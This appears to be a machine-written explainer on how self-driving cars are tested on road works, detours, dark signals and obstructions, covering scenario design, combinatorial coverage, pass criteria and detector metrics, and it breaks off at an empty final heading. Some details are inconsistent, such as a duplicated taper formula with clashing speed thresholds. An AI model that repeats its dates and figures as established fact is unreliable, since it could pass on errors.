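# Testing self-driving cars on road works, detours, dead traffic signals and obstructions

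## Why abnormal road conditions are hard for a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within stated limits. Companies already run them as taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and they drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

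Most of those miles pass in ordinary traffic, where the lanes match the map and the signals work. Problems tend to arise when this isn't the case. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic signals, and in 2026 the company recalled its freeway-capable cars after some of them drove into construction zones. Road works, detours, dead signals and obstructions are all border conditions, meaning road situations at or beyond the edge of what a developer designed and trained the system for. Testing a car on them first requires knowing how the car drives and which part of its driving each condition disrupts.

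### From sensor data to a path

A self-driving car carries cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also carries a detailed map of things that normally stay put, such as lane edges, stop lines and traffic signals. Its software compares the sensor readings with the map to work out where the car is within its lane. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew that anything that confounds the sensors or the map is a problem. Abnormal road conditions often confound both the sensors and the map.

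Engineers usually divide the rest of the work into three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and reads the signals and signs. Prediction estimates where each moving object will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning generates candidate paths for the car, scores them and selects one, which the steering, motor and brakes then follow. The cycle repeats many times a second.

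Regulators divide the same job slightly differently. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a "dynamic driving task" that includes detecting and classifying objects, planning manoeuvres, steering and braking, but not choosing destinations and waypoints. California approved the new rules on 28 April, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced.

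The scoring step in planning deserves a closer look, because a car can perceive a closed lane perfectly well and still drive into it. In a common textbook design the planner gives each candidate path a cost:

J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c measures one undesirable thing about the path, such as closeness to another vehicle, hard braking or entry into a closed lane. Each weight w sets how much that thing counts. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose the total is 6 for staying in a coned-off lane and 9 for moving left, close in front of a fast truck. The planner will stay in the coned-off lane, even if braking to a stop would have been better but was not among the options it generated. Some newer systems replace the separate stages with a single neural network that engineers train "end to end", from sensor data to driving. The same errors can still happen, but they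 are harder to trace to a stage.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work: types of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A developer can change these limits quickly. After a problem with flooded roads in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a stopgap, according to a recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. But a car can stay within its domain most easily when it can check conditions before setting off. Rainstorms are usually forecast, whereas a burst water main or a power cut can suddenly affect a street that was well inside the domain a minute earlier.

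### When the software cannot resolve the scene

During road testing, a backup driver, also called a safety driver, sits behind the wheel. The California DMV expects this person to monitor the road and the system and to be able to take over immediately. The backup driver can step in without waiting for an alert from the software. In driverless operation, the car runs on public roads with no backup driver in it to step in.

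Remote assistance helps self-driving cars handle some abnormal road conditions. California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who give the car information or advice, from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time. Waymo uses remote assistants, who answer requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously. The driving software can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

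People disagree about how much safety depends on remote assistants. Waymo has likened the arrangement to phoning a friend. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, rejects that comparison. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of a car that asks whether a traffic light is red. If the assistant answers wrongly, the software has no realistic way to detect the error before the car accelerates into the intersection. He seems right about this case, since the car asked because its own reading of the light was poor.

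Remote assistance also depends on the software first recognising that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. A car that has confidently misread a scene sends no request, so remote staff cannot help it, although a backup driver watching the road still might.

When a self-driving car cannot or should not continue its trip, its last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Waymo tells passengers on a help page that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. Stopping is low-risk beside a quiet kerb but more dangerous in a live freeway lane, where the car itself becomes an obstruction.

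### Four kinds of border condition

The more common terms in the field are "edge case" and "long tail". An edge case is a single rare situation that the system may handle wrongly, and the long tail is the very large set of situations that are each rare but together common. Koopman counts anything under-represented in a system's training data as an edge case for that system, even if people often see it on the street. High-visibility vests, for example, are a common sight, but they are rare in training data from drives that avoided construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing.

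"Border condition" is a narrower term than "edge case" because it refers to the state of the road. Ed Olson of the self-driving company May Mobility gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, which is an edge case on a normal road. A coned-off lane is a border condition, and it is hard to handle mostly because the usual guides to driving are no longer reliable.

**Road works** make the map wrong. If a crew shifts a lane two metres to the left, the stored lane edges could lead into a trench. The old paint may lead there too, in which case it conflicts with the cones and the software has to decide which to follow. Small details can also reverse the right response. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they mean to, and then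 go. At the worker's sign, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but the car has to recognise what they mean in combination.

**Detours** make the car's planned route wrong, as well as its lane. California's rules define a detour as a route that a public agency designates to take traffic around a temporary closure. The car has to notice the closure, abandon its planned route and follow temporary signs, perhaps through several turns. This goes beyond the dynamic driving task, because somebody or something has to choose new waypoints. A detour can also take the car outside its operational design domain. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the police send a car along an alternate route that ends on a highway it may not use. The car then cannot both follow the officer's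 directions and stay within its domain, and its only remaining option may be to stop.

A dead traffic signal removes a cue that the car normally uses. Most US states treat one as an all-way stop. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop as if STOP signs controlled the intersection in all directions, then proceed cautiously when it is safe. Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code (2005 edition, hosted by Justia), when two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right, except that a driver whose road ends at the intersection yields to traffic on the road that continues.

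That rule is easy to program, but the car must first establish that the signal is dead, and a dead signal gives the camera no light to detect. The camera may also detect no light from a working signal because the sun is low, a truck blocks the view or the lamp faces another street. If the software wrongly concludes that the signal is dead, the car may stop briefly and then drive through a red light. If it mistakes a dead signal for a working one, the car waits for a green light that will not come. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they may ask a remote assistant to confirm, according to a company post quoted by Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre. Even when the car correctly identifies a dead signal, it must still get through a busy crossing where drivers use nods and waves to agree who goes next.

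**Obstructions** range from a dropped ladder to a fallen tree or a flooded underpass. The map and lane markings still show an open road, so the car has to judge whether it is open. It can also detect an obstruction and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing on the flood problem, says that on higher-speed roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

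In any of these settings, a person's gestures can override the ordinary cues. A police officer at an intersection may wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one. The software has to work out who has that authority, what the gesture means and how long the order lasts. A Waymo car got the last of these wrong. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the filing, dates the crash to 8 May 2026. It says the car stopped on the officer's signal, cross-traffic blocked the view, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The system needs to remember an order to stop even when it can no longer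 see the person who gave it.

Police sometimes signal to drivers by the way they drive. Hogan describes the rolling road block, in which a California Highway Patrol car zigzags slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. A driver new to the state can guess what this means and stay behind, but in November 2026 a Waymo car tried to get past the patrol car.

### A coned lane that the map does not show

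A self-driving car may be in the right-hand lane of a two-lane city street, due to turn right in half a mile, when its stored map is out of date. Workers closed that lane an hour ago, but the map still shows it open.

The first sign of a lane closure is an orange sign, followed by a slanting row of cones. If the software identifies the cones from 80 metres away, it has about five seconds before the car reaches them at 35 miles an hour, and less than three at a freeway speed of 65. The perception system has to detect each small cone, then treat the row as a boundary that closes the lane, overriding the map. The prediction system has to account for cars ahead merging left and for a worker possibly stepping out. The planning system then has to search for a gap on the left, slow the car, and cancel the planned right turn if the closure runs past it.

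Cones at real road works are seldom neatly placed. The newsletter Changing Lanes gives the example of two lanes narrowing into one, with some cones out of line and others on their sides, so that it is unclear which lane is closed. In such a case, a Waymo car may send a question to a human assistant. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant can view live video and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. The assistant may confirm which lane the cones close, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software considers the answer alongside its own data while the scene keeps changing. It may still stop the car, and if the car cannot restart by itself, roadside staff may have to drive it away.

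The simplest failure is that the car never detects the closure. A van may hide the sign, or the cones may be too far apart or too dim at night for the perception system to detect them in time. The car then relies on its map, which still shows the road as open, and drives on as normal.

The car may also detect every cone but misinterpret the row. It might treat the cones as separate objects to steer around, or mistake the open lane for the closed one. From outside, this can look the same as failing to detect the cones, but the difference matters to a tester because more sensitive detection won't help software that has already detected them.

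The car may also read the closure correctly but put avoiding another hazard first, as in the earlier cost example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's filing for the freeway work-zone recall, says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A failure to recognise the zone could mean that the car missed the closure or misread it.

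When a self-driving car asks a person for help, that person can make a mistake. TechYes' *Waymo driverless stuck traffic roadside assistance video* recounts a 2021 ride in which cones blocked the lane a Waymo car was trying to turn into. The car requested help, but the remote specialist gave it incorrect guidance, and roadside staff had to complete the trip.

### Rare for one car, routine for a fleet

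In May 2026, when Waymo suspended freeway service over its cars' performance in work zones, it said its vehicles pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* and SFist (2026) both reported the figure. As reported there, the company's own count does not separate freeways from city streets, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for freeway work zones, where the problems occurred.

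Waymo had roughly 3,800 cars at the time, so 10,000 passages through road works a day come to two or three per car. Road works are therefore common even for one car, but a particular awkward arrangement of them is rare. If a certain layout of cones and signs turned up once in 100,000 passages, the fleet would meet it every ten days, while a single car would meet it about once a century.

If one self-driving car fails to handle a road closure, the next may well fail too, because a closure can last for hours and the cars that pass it run much the same software. Recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list three closed-lane incidents on 9 November 2026. By then the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars.

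## Turning road works and obstructions into test scenarios

When a self-driving car drives into a closed lane, engineers who want to fix the fault have to recreate the same cones, signs, light and traffic, change the software, and run the test again. "The car may miss a lane closure" is too vague to test, because two testers would set up different closures and could easily get opposite results. The engineers need a scenario, which is a description of a road situation and how it unfolds, precise enough to test.

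### From a sentence to fixed values

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed writing scenarios at three levels of detail. At the functional level, scenarios are written in plain words so that experts can discuss and add to them. For example, a car approaches a closed right-hand lane on a freeway at night, with a truck beside it.

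A logical scenario turns those words into parameters with ranges. The taper, the slanting row of cones that moves traffic out of the lane, might be 390 to 975 feet long, and the truck might travel at 50 to 65 miles an hour. Engineers can attach probabilities to the ranges and add conditions that link the parameters, such as requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it passes.

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. It gives every parameter a single value, such as 780 feet for the length of a taper and 58 mph for the speed of a truck.

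The vaguer levels are still useful, because a team working out what could go wrong needs sentences it can discuss, and ranges make good technical requirements. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that used a United Nations regulation to write logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system. But a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, so someone must choose which to run.

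### A layer for temporary changes

Scenario writers also need a way to avoid leaving things out. The German research project PEGASUS developed a model for highways that sorts everything in a scene into six layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined the model and extended it to city streets.

| Layer | Examples |
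|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, permanent markings, signs, traffic signals |
| 2. Roadside structures | Guardrails, buildings, street lamps |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Cones, roadwork signs, covered markings, a fallen tree |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, an excavator |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, darkness, a wet road |
| 6. Digital information | The state of a traffic signal, wireless messages about a closure |

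Most border conditions involve layer 3, whose contents stay the same for the whole scenario. A tree lying across the road or a standing cone belongs in layer 3, but a falling tree or a cone that a truck is knocking over belongs in layer 4. A traffic signal's equipment is in layer 1 and its current state is in layer 6. A blackout would therefore change layer 6 and the street lighting in layer 5, but not the road itself.

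Separating the layers helps testers find the cause of a failure. They can keep layers 1 and 2 fixed and run the same bend twice, once open and once with cones. If the car fails only with the cones, the temporary change is the likely cause. Testers can also test the planning software without weather or roadside clutter, which mainly affect perception.

The model describes the physical scene and leaves out what any one car can see of it. If a van hides a roadwork sign, the tester has to work out the blocked view from the positions of the van, the sign and the car. An earlier version of the model listed digital map data under layer 6, which seems a sensible place to record that the car's stored map still shows a closed lane as open.

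### Where scenarios come from

Driving logs are the most direct source of test scenarios. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers pick concrete scenarios out of a recorded drive. They assign each one to a logical scenario whose parameter ranges include its values, or create a new logical scenario if none fits. Logs preserve details that people writing scenarios at a desk tend to forget, such as crooked cones and half-erased paint. But they contain only what the fleet has encountered, so a fleet that stays off freeways will have no logs of freeway closures.

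Test scenarios can be built from reports of real crashes. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used reports that companies file with NHTSA. A language model cut each report's narrative down to what a simulator needed, turned it into a scenario, and adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together. Of 2,295 records, 1,911 had a narrative that the companies had not redacted, and 235 of those involved movements simple enough for the simulator.

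Only nine of the 235 crashes happened in a work zone, which is weak support for Parashar and Fan's inference that work-zone crashes are rare. The cars may have driven very little through work zones, and a car that enters an empty coned-off lane without hitting anything may never produce a crash report.

Parashar and Fan grouped the crashes by type and ran one scenario from each of the 20 groups with a simple simulated driver. Four ended in a collision before any adjustment, and all four contained a work zone, though in one case the language model had added it by mistake. The simulated driver kept its distance from other vehicles but often ran into cones. It followed a basic car-following rule, so these results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. Still, a random sample of 20 crash records would have had a roughly 45 per cent chance of including no work zones, and so of missing this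 driver's worst weakness.

Official layouts show what road crews mean to build. In the United States the source is Part 6 of the national traffic-control manual, FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), from the Federal Highway Administration. It divides a work zone into an advance warning area, a transition area where the taper moves traffic over, an activity area and a termination area. At 45 miles an hour or more, the minimum taper for a lane that has to merge into another is:

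L = W × S

Above 40 miles an hour, the formula for the taper that closes a lane is L = W × S, where L is the length in feet, W the width of the closed lane in feet and S the speed in miles an hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 miles an hour needs a 780-foot taper. At 40 or below, the formula is L = W × S² / 60, so the same lane on a 35-mile-an-hour street needs 245 feet. On freeways, the recommended spacing of three warning signs puts the furthest one 5,140 feet before the taper, which gives a car that detects it at 65 miles an hour almost a minute's notice.

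Testers can also use the manual to find devices that a car could misread. One machine that stands in for a flagger (a worker who directs traffic) shows a steady red light for "stop" and a flashing yellow for "proceed". It has no green light, so a car that mistook it for an ordinary signal might never move off. FHWA warns that the manual's typical layouts do not cover every situation and expects crews to adapt them to the site, so testers who used only these layouts would mostly be testing tidy work zones.

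Hazard analysis can produce scenarios that nobody has yet recorded or drawn. Engineers take an operating situation, suppose that some function goes wrong in it, and work out the consequences. At a lane closure, they might suppose that the software misses every third cone, or loses track of an arrow board once a truck hides it. Menzel and colleagues describe the rating system in ISO 26262, an international standard on failures in vehicle electronics. The system scores each hazardous situation by how often it arises, how severe the harm could be, and how well people could control it. In driverless operation, the only people who can act to avoid the crash are other road users.

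The method can be exhaustive if the setting is small enough. Bagschik and colleagues, whose work Menzel's team summarises, examined every combination of scene elements together with functional failures for an unmanned vehicle that protects road works on the hard shoulder of German motorways. A citywide taxi service has far too many elements to examine every combination.

### Known and unknown hazards

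A car can drive into a work zone even when none of its components is faulty. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. If the sensors work but the software fails to treat a row of cones as a boundary, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies" (ISO, 2022). These include poor performance and gaps in the specification, where nobody decided what the car should do.

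ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves safely in them. For a lane closure, the four areas might look like this:

- **Known and safe:** a standard daytime closure that the car has passed many times.
- **Known and unsafe:** widely spaced cones at night, which the car has failed in tests. The developer can repair the software or keep the car away from such closures.
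- **Unknown and unsafe:** an arrangement that nobody has thought of and that would defeat the car.
- **Unknown and safe:** an odd arrangement that nobody has considered but that the car would handle anyway.

The developer has to shrink both unsafe areas. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, an explainer from an engineering-software company, gives priority to discovering unknown hazards so that engineers can work on them. ASAM, an automotive standards body, says a developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones.

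Scenario tests can directly support the first of these claims, but they cannot settle the second, because nobody can write a test for a situation they have not thought of. Developers have to estimate the risk from such situations statistically, using driving data. Many situations fall between the two, because engineers know about each element but have never tested the elements together.

### One lane closure, 11,664 combinations

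Suppose a tester wants to examine the closure of a 12-foot right-hand lane on a 65 mph freeway. They choose eight parameters, including taper length, and a few values for each. The taper lengths range from 50% to 125% of the official minimum.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Cone spacing | 20, 40, 60 or 80 feet |
| Taper length | 390, 585, 780 or 975 feet |
| Warning sign | Visible, hidden by a truck ahead, or missing |
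| Light | Day, dusk or night |
| Weather | Dry, rain or fog |
| Worker | None, behind the cones, or stepping towards the open lane |
| Lane markings | Old lines removed, old lines visible, or old and temporary lines both visible |
| Adjacent traffic | None, traffic with gaps, or too dense to merge |

The number of combinations is 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 11,664. At 20 minutes each, staging them all on a test track would take 3,888 hours. Simulation is much quicker, but these combinations cover only one type of closure on one type of road.

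Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by not requiring every full combination. In a pairwise set, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. The table contains 295 such pairs, and a single test includes 28 of them. The set still needs at least 16 tests, because cone spacing and taper length alone make 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and each test can include only one of those. Covering every triple needs at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests. The best set that a software tool finds may be somewhat larger than these minimums. At 20 minutes each, 48 tests would take two working days.

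Combinatorial testing avoids more tests as the number of parameters grows. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives the example of ten parameters with two values each, where 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three parameters and an exhaustive set would take 1,024.

A pairwise set can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. For example, a car might enter the closed lane only when the cones are 80 feet apart, it is night, and the old lane lines are still visible. One test might have 80-foot spacing at night with the old lines removed, another 80-foot spacing by day with the old lines visible, and a third 40-foot spacing at night with the old lines visible. The car would pass all three tests. Together they cover every pair of the dangerous conditions, so the set can meet the pairwise requirement without testing all three conditions at once.

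Cone spacing, light and lane markings have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible combinations. Each test covers only one, so any set of 16 tests leaves out at least 20.

A test set that covers every combination of three conditions would catch this failure, provided that its three conditions always cause it, but could miss a failure that needs four. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from NIST, the US measurement-standards agency, describes a real fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car.

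How many conditions the tests should combine depends on how many it usually takes to cause a failure. LogiGear Magazine reports that testing three-way combinations exposed roughly 90 per cent of the bugs in four studies of software. According to NIST, all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, and testing every five-way to seven-way combination can give high assurance. For this lane closure, five-way coverage needs at least 432 tests and seven-way coverage at least 3,888, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a track.

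A 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, quoted by NIST, also gives some support from driving research. Three-way tests of automated driving functions found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests did not do so in every experiment. But work zones may be harder than average because they break several driving assumptions at once. *WZPlanner* (2026) notes that lanes can narrow, shoulders can become travel lanes, and detours can be missing from the map. Three-way tests therefore look like a reasonable minimum for work zones, and pairs look too weak.

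Even full coverage of the table would leave gaps. A neural network might detect cones spaced 60 or 80 feet apart but miss them at 70, a value the tester never chose. The table also omits toppled cones, so no combination of its entries can reveal a problem with them. NIST itself calls testing systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

### Coverage in published work-zone tests

Developers can also use the same arithmetic to evaluate tests that weren't designed this way. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any existing set of tests includes. For example, a developer could go through a year of driving logs and count how many of the 1,908 triples in the lane-closure table its cars had encountered.

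No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give such a figure for work zones, although two come fairly close. *WorkIng* (2026) provides six types of highway work zone, based on FHWA guidance, for the driving simulator CARLA. Each comes in two versions, one with a clear approach and one in which a vehicle ahead hides the signs and barriers. Testers can place them on almost any stretch of simulated road. *WorkIng* describes the possible variety as open-ended, which is useful for producing tests but gives no total to measure them against. The six types cannot represent all 54 of FHWA's drawings of typical layouts.

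Parashar and Fan do give a total: their 20 tests covered 11 of the 25 kinds of crash scenario their categories allowed, or 44 per cent. The records contained 14 of the 25. However, they classify work zones only as "yes" or "no", so every coned intersection counts the same and a developer could score 100 per cent without varying the cones.

Researchers have not agreed on what coverage should mean, and Parashar and Fan list this as a limitation of their work. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also treats coverage as an open challenge. For now, a company that claims to have covered work zones should publish its list of parameters and values with its coverage percentage, because the percentage means little without them.

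### Deciding what counts as a pass

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with criteria for passing and failing. The simplest criteria are physical ones, which require the car to hit nothing and keep a minimum gap. They are easy to measure, but a car can often meet them by stopping and staying put.

Suppose cones close one of a street's two lanes, and the car, uncertain of the layout, stops in the open lane. It has hit nothing, so a tester who ends the run then will record a pass. But an ambulance arriving behind the car thirty seconds later cannot get through. To see this failure, the tester has to include an ambulance in the scenario and keep it running after the car stops.

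They also need a criterion for clearing the way. It could require the car to leave a gap wide enough for an ambulance within, say, 15 seconds of the ambulance coming into view, without entering the area where people are working. If the car can't leave such a gap, the test could require it to contact remote assistance at once and hold still. The 15 seconds is a judgement, and reasonable people could pick another number, but they should pick it before the test, when nobody knows how the car will do.

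A criterion such as "never cross a solid line" is easy to automate, but it would fail a car that correctly followed a worker's directions across one. FHWA allows permanent markings to stay visible during shorter jobs even where they conflict with the path traffic should take, but says crews should then use other devices to emphasise the right path. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of driving questions that vary by country, requires a driver in the United States to obey the flagger, and in its British example temporary rules override the default markings. A better criterion would compare the car's path with the one the worker and the cones have left open.

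That permission needs limits, or the car might cross a solid line for anybody who waves. A tester can check this with two scenarios. In one, a worker with a sign directs the car across the line and the far lane is clear. In the other, a bystander in a high-visibility vest waves from the pavement while the normal lane is open. The car should cross in the first and stay in its lane in the second, so software that always crosses or never crosses will fail one of them.

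Sometimes the criteria conflict and somebody has to rank them. Avoiding injury clearly comes before obeying lane markings. It is less obvious how long a car should block an ambulance before it may edge into an empty coned-off lane, where there could be a trench. If the developer hasn't decided this, the car's specification has a gap, which is one of the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers.

At present the developer can largely settle such questions in private. A contributor to Streetsblog, a transport news site, argues that federal performance standards should change this. Manufacturers would have to identify the high-risk conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts, and demonstrate what the car does in each. The proposal seems sound but incomplete, because a demonstration only shows that the car does what its maker intended.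 A regulator would also have to judge whether that behaviour is right, and might want to ask ambulance crews and road workers first.

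## Testing whether the car recognises a work zone, a dead signal or an obstacle

Before setting up a scenario with a moving car, engineers can check whether its software recognises what the sensors have recorded. They collect camera images, and often lidar and radar data, and people label every cone, sign and obstacle in them. The engineers then run the software on the same recordings and compare its output with the labels. The tests are easy to repeat, so a team can run all of them again after each change to the software. They can reveal a lane closure that the software misses or misreads, but not how the car would respond to it.

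### Misses and false alarms

A detector usually gives each thing it reports a confidence between 0 and 1, and engineers choose how high the confidence must be before the car reacts. Suppose they test an obstacle detector on ten hours of recordings that contain 100 real obstacles. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Confidence needed | Obstacles found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | False alarms per hour |
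|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 2 | 97% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 89% | 80% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 95 | 50% | 95% | 9.5 |

Precision is the share of reported obstacles that are real. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the software reports, which is 80 out of 100 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 finds 15 more obstacles but also produces 85 more false alarms.

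A false alarm may be a plastic bag, a puff of steam or a shadow. Braking hard for one can hurt the people in the car, and the driver behind may run into it, so engineers can't simply pick the lowest threshold. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, M the harm from hitting it and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

This is the same as p > F / (F + M). If hitting the object would be 49 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at anything above a 2 per cent chance. A truck close behind makes a needless stop more dangerous, and if hitting the object is then only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The threshold should therefore vary with the situation, and slowing gently while the sensors collect more data is often better than either stopping or not slowing at all. The formula also requires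 true probabilities, and a detector's confidence of 0.2 may not mean a one-in-five chance.

Precision also depends on how many obstacles the testers put in the recordings. The example has one every six minutes. Ordinary roads might have one in ten hours, and the same detector at the 0.2 threshold would still raise about 95 false alarms in that time. Its precision would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

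The number of false alarms per hour is a better guide to how the car would behave in service, provided the testers use long recordings of ordinary driving. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false detection in one image out of 10,000 means 3.6 false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce the false alarm rate by making the software wait until an object appears in three images in a row before reporting it. The extra two images take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour covers about six metres.

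Researchers who compare detectors mostly use average precision, or AP, which combines the results at all thresholds. Suppose there are four real obstacles and the detector reports five things. From most to least confident, they are real, real, false, real and false. Precision is 100 per cent at the first and second real obstacles and 75 per cent at the third. The detector never finds the fourth, which counts as zero, so the average of the four figures is 69 per cent. AP is convenient for ranking detectors, but a car runs at one threshold, and engineers still need the precision and recall at that threshold.

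A detection also has to be in the right place. Testers divide the area where the software's outline overlaps the one drawn by a human by the total area the two cover, and commonly require a result of at least 50 per cent. A rectangular outline shifted sideways by a third of its width only just passes. For a distant cone nine pixels wide, that is a shift of three pixels.

### ROADWork

Older driving datasets contain few work zones, and their labels seldom go beyond cones. To fill this gap, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gathered 7,416 images from 18 American cities for *ROADWork Dataset* (2024). They took about a third of the images with a phone around Pittsburgh and drew the rest from road-inspection videos. Annotators outlined 15 kinds of object, including drums, barriers, workers and arrow boards. They also transcribed the temporary signs, which carried 360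 different texts.

The team first tried two existing "open-vocabulary" detectors, which look for whatever object a user names in words. The better one scored an AP of 4.2 out of 100. A standard detector that the team trained on ROADWork scored 29.9. False alarms and loose outlines also lower AP, so this score doesn't mean that the detector found 30 per cent of the objects. When its outlines had to overlap the true ones by only 50 per cent, the trained detector scored 48.3.

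Pasting cut-out objects into other training images raised the overall score slightly, to 30.4, but lowered the score for small objects from 16.0 to 13.3. That seems a poor trade-off for a self-driving car, because a cone looks small in the image while there is still time to change lanes.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the trained detector to search two older image collections for unlabelled work zones. In one, BDD100K, it found 411 images with a precision of 84.9 per cent, while an open-vocabulary detector found 32 with a precision of 52.4 per cent. The comparison omits recall because nobody knows how many work zones BDD100K contains. The search rule required work-zone objects to fill at least a tenth of the image. This is reasonable for searching an archive, but by the time a work zone fills that much of a car's view, the taper may already have begun.

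Detectors trained with labels from only one city did worse in other cities than detectors trained with labels from every city, even with methods meant to adapt them. When a detection had to overlap the labelled object by 50 per cent to count, the gap was 5.4 points for cones, which look much alike everywhere, and 20.7 points for vertical panels. A company that opens in a new city should therefore score its detector separately on that city's work zones, because a national average could easily hide the drop.

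Reading the signs showed a trade-off between precision and recall in real data. An existing text reader got 98.4 per cent of the characters it reported right (precision) but found only 65.8 per cent of those on the signs (recall). When the team first located each sign and ran the reader on a cropped image of it, recall rose to 78.9 per cent and precision fell to 84.2 per cent. Enlarging the crops improved both a little. On the smallest signs, even the best version read only about a third of the words correctly. Dirt and vandalism caused errors even close up, and one "Keep Right" was misread as "Keep Bight".

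Nearly all the ROADWork images show daylight and decent weather, so a good score is weak evidence that a car would recognise widely spaced cones at night. The images also come from single cameras. A robotaxi with lidar can detect a solid object in the lane without identifying it, so it would probably miss fewer barriers than the models tested on these images, though lidar helps much less with reading signs.

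### Objects that nobody listed

A detector trained on 15 kinds of object has no category for a mattress. It may miss the mattress or give it the closest label it has. Benchmarks for unknown objects test whether software can at least mark such an object as unfamiliar.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) sets two tasks. In the first, the software must mark any kind of object that was absent from its training, wherever it appears. In the second, the obstacle task, it must mark everything lying on the road, familiar or not. The obstacle task is closer to what a self-driving car must do, because a bicycle lying in the lane is an obstacle even though it is a familiar object. This task has 327 images. A detector that found an obstacle in every one of 327 independent trials could still have a true miss rate of almost 1 per cent, which is too high for a fleet.

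Some tests score individual pixels, which favours large objects. If a mattress covers 20,000 pixels and a brick 200, software that finds only the mattress has marked 99 per cent of the obstacle pixels but only half of the obstacles. *OoDIS* (2024) combines three earlier datasets, including both from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and scores whole objects by average precision, so missing a brick lowers the score as much as missing a mattress. Counting objects seems better for road safety, although a car should respond differently to a brick and a mattress.

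These are collections of chosen images, so a tester can't use them to measure a realistic rate of false alarms per hour. The tester would have to run the same detector over many hours of empty road.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

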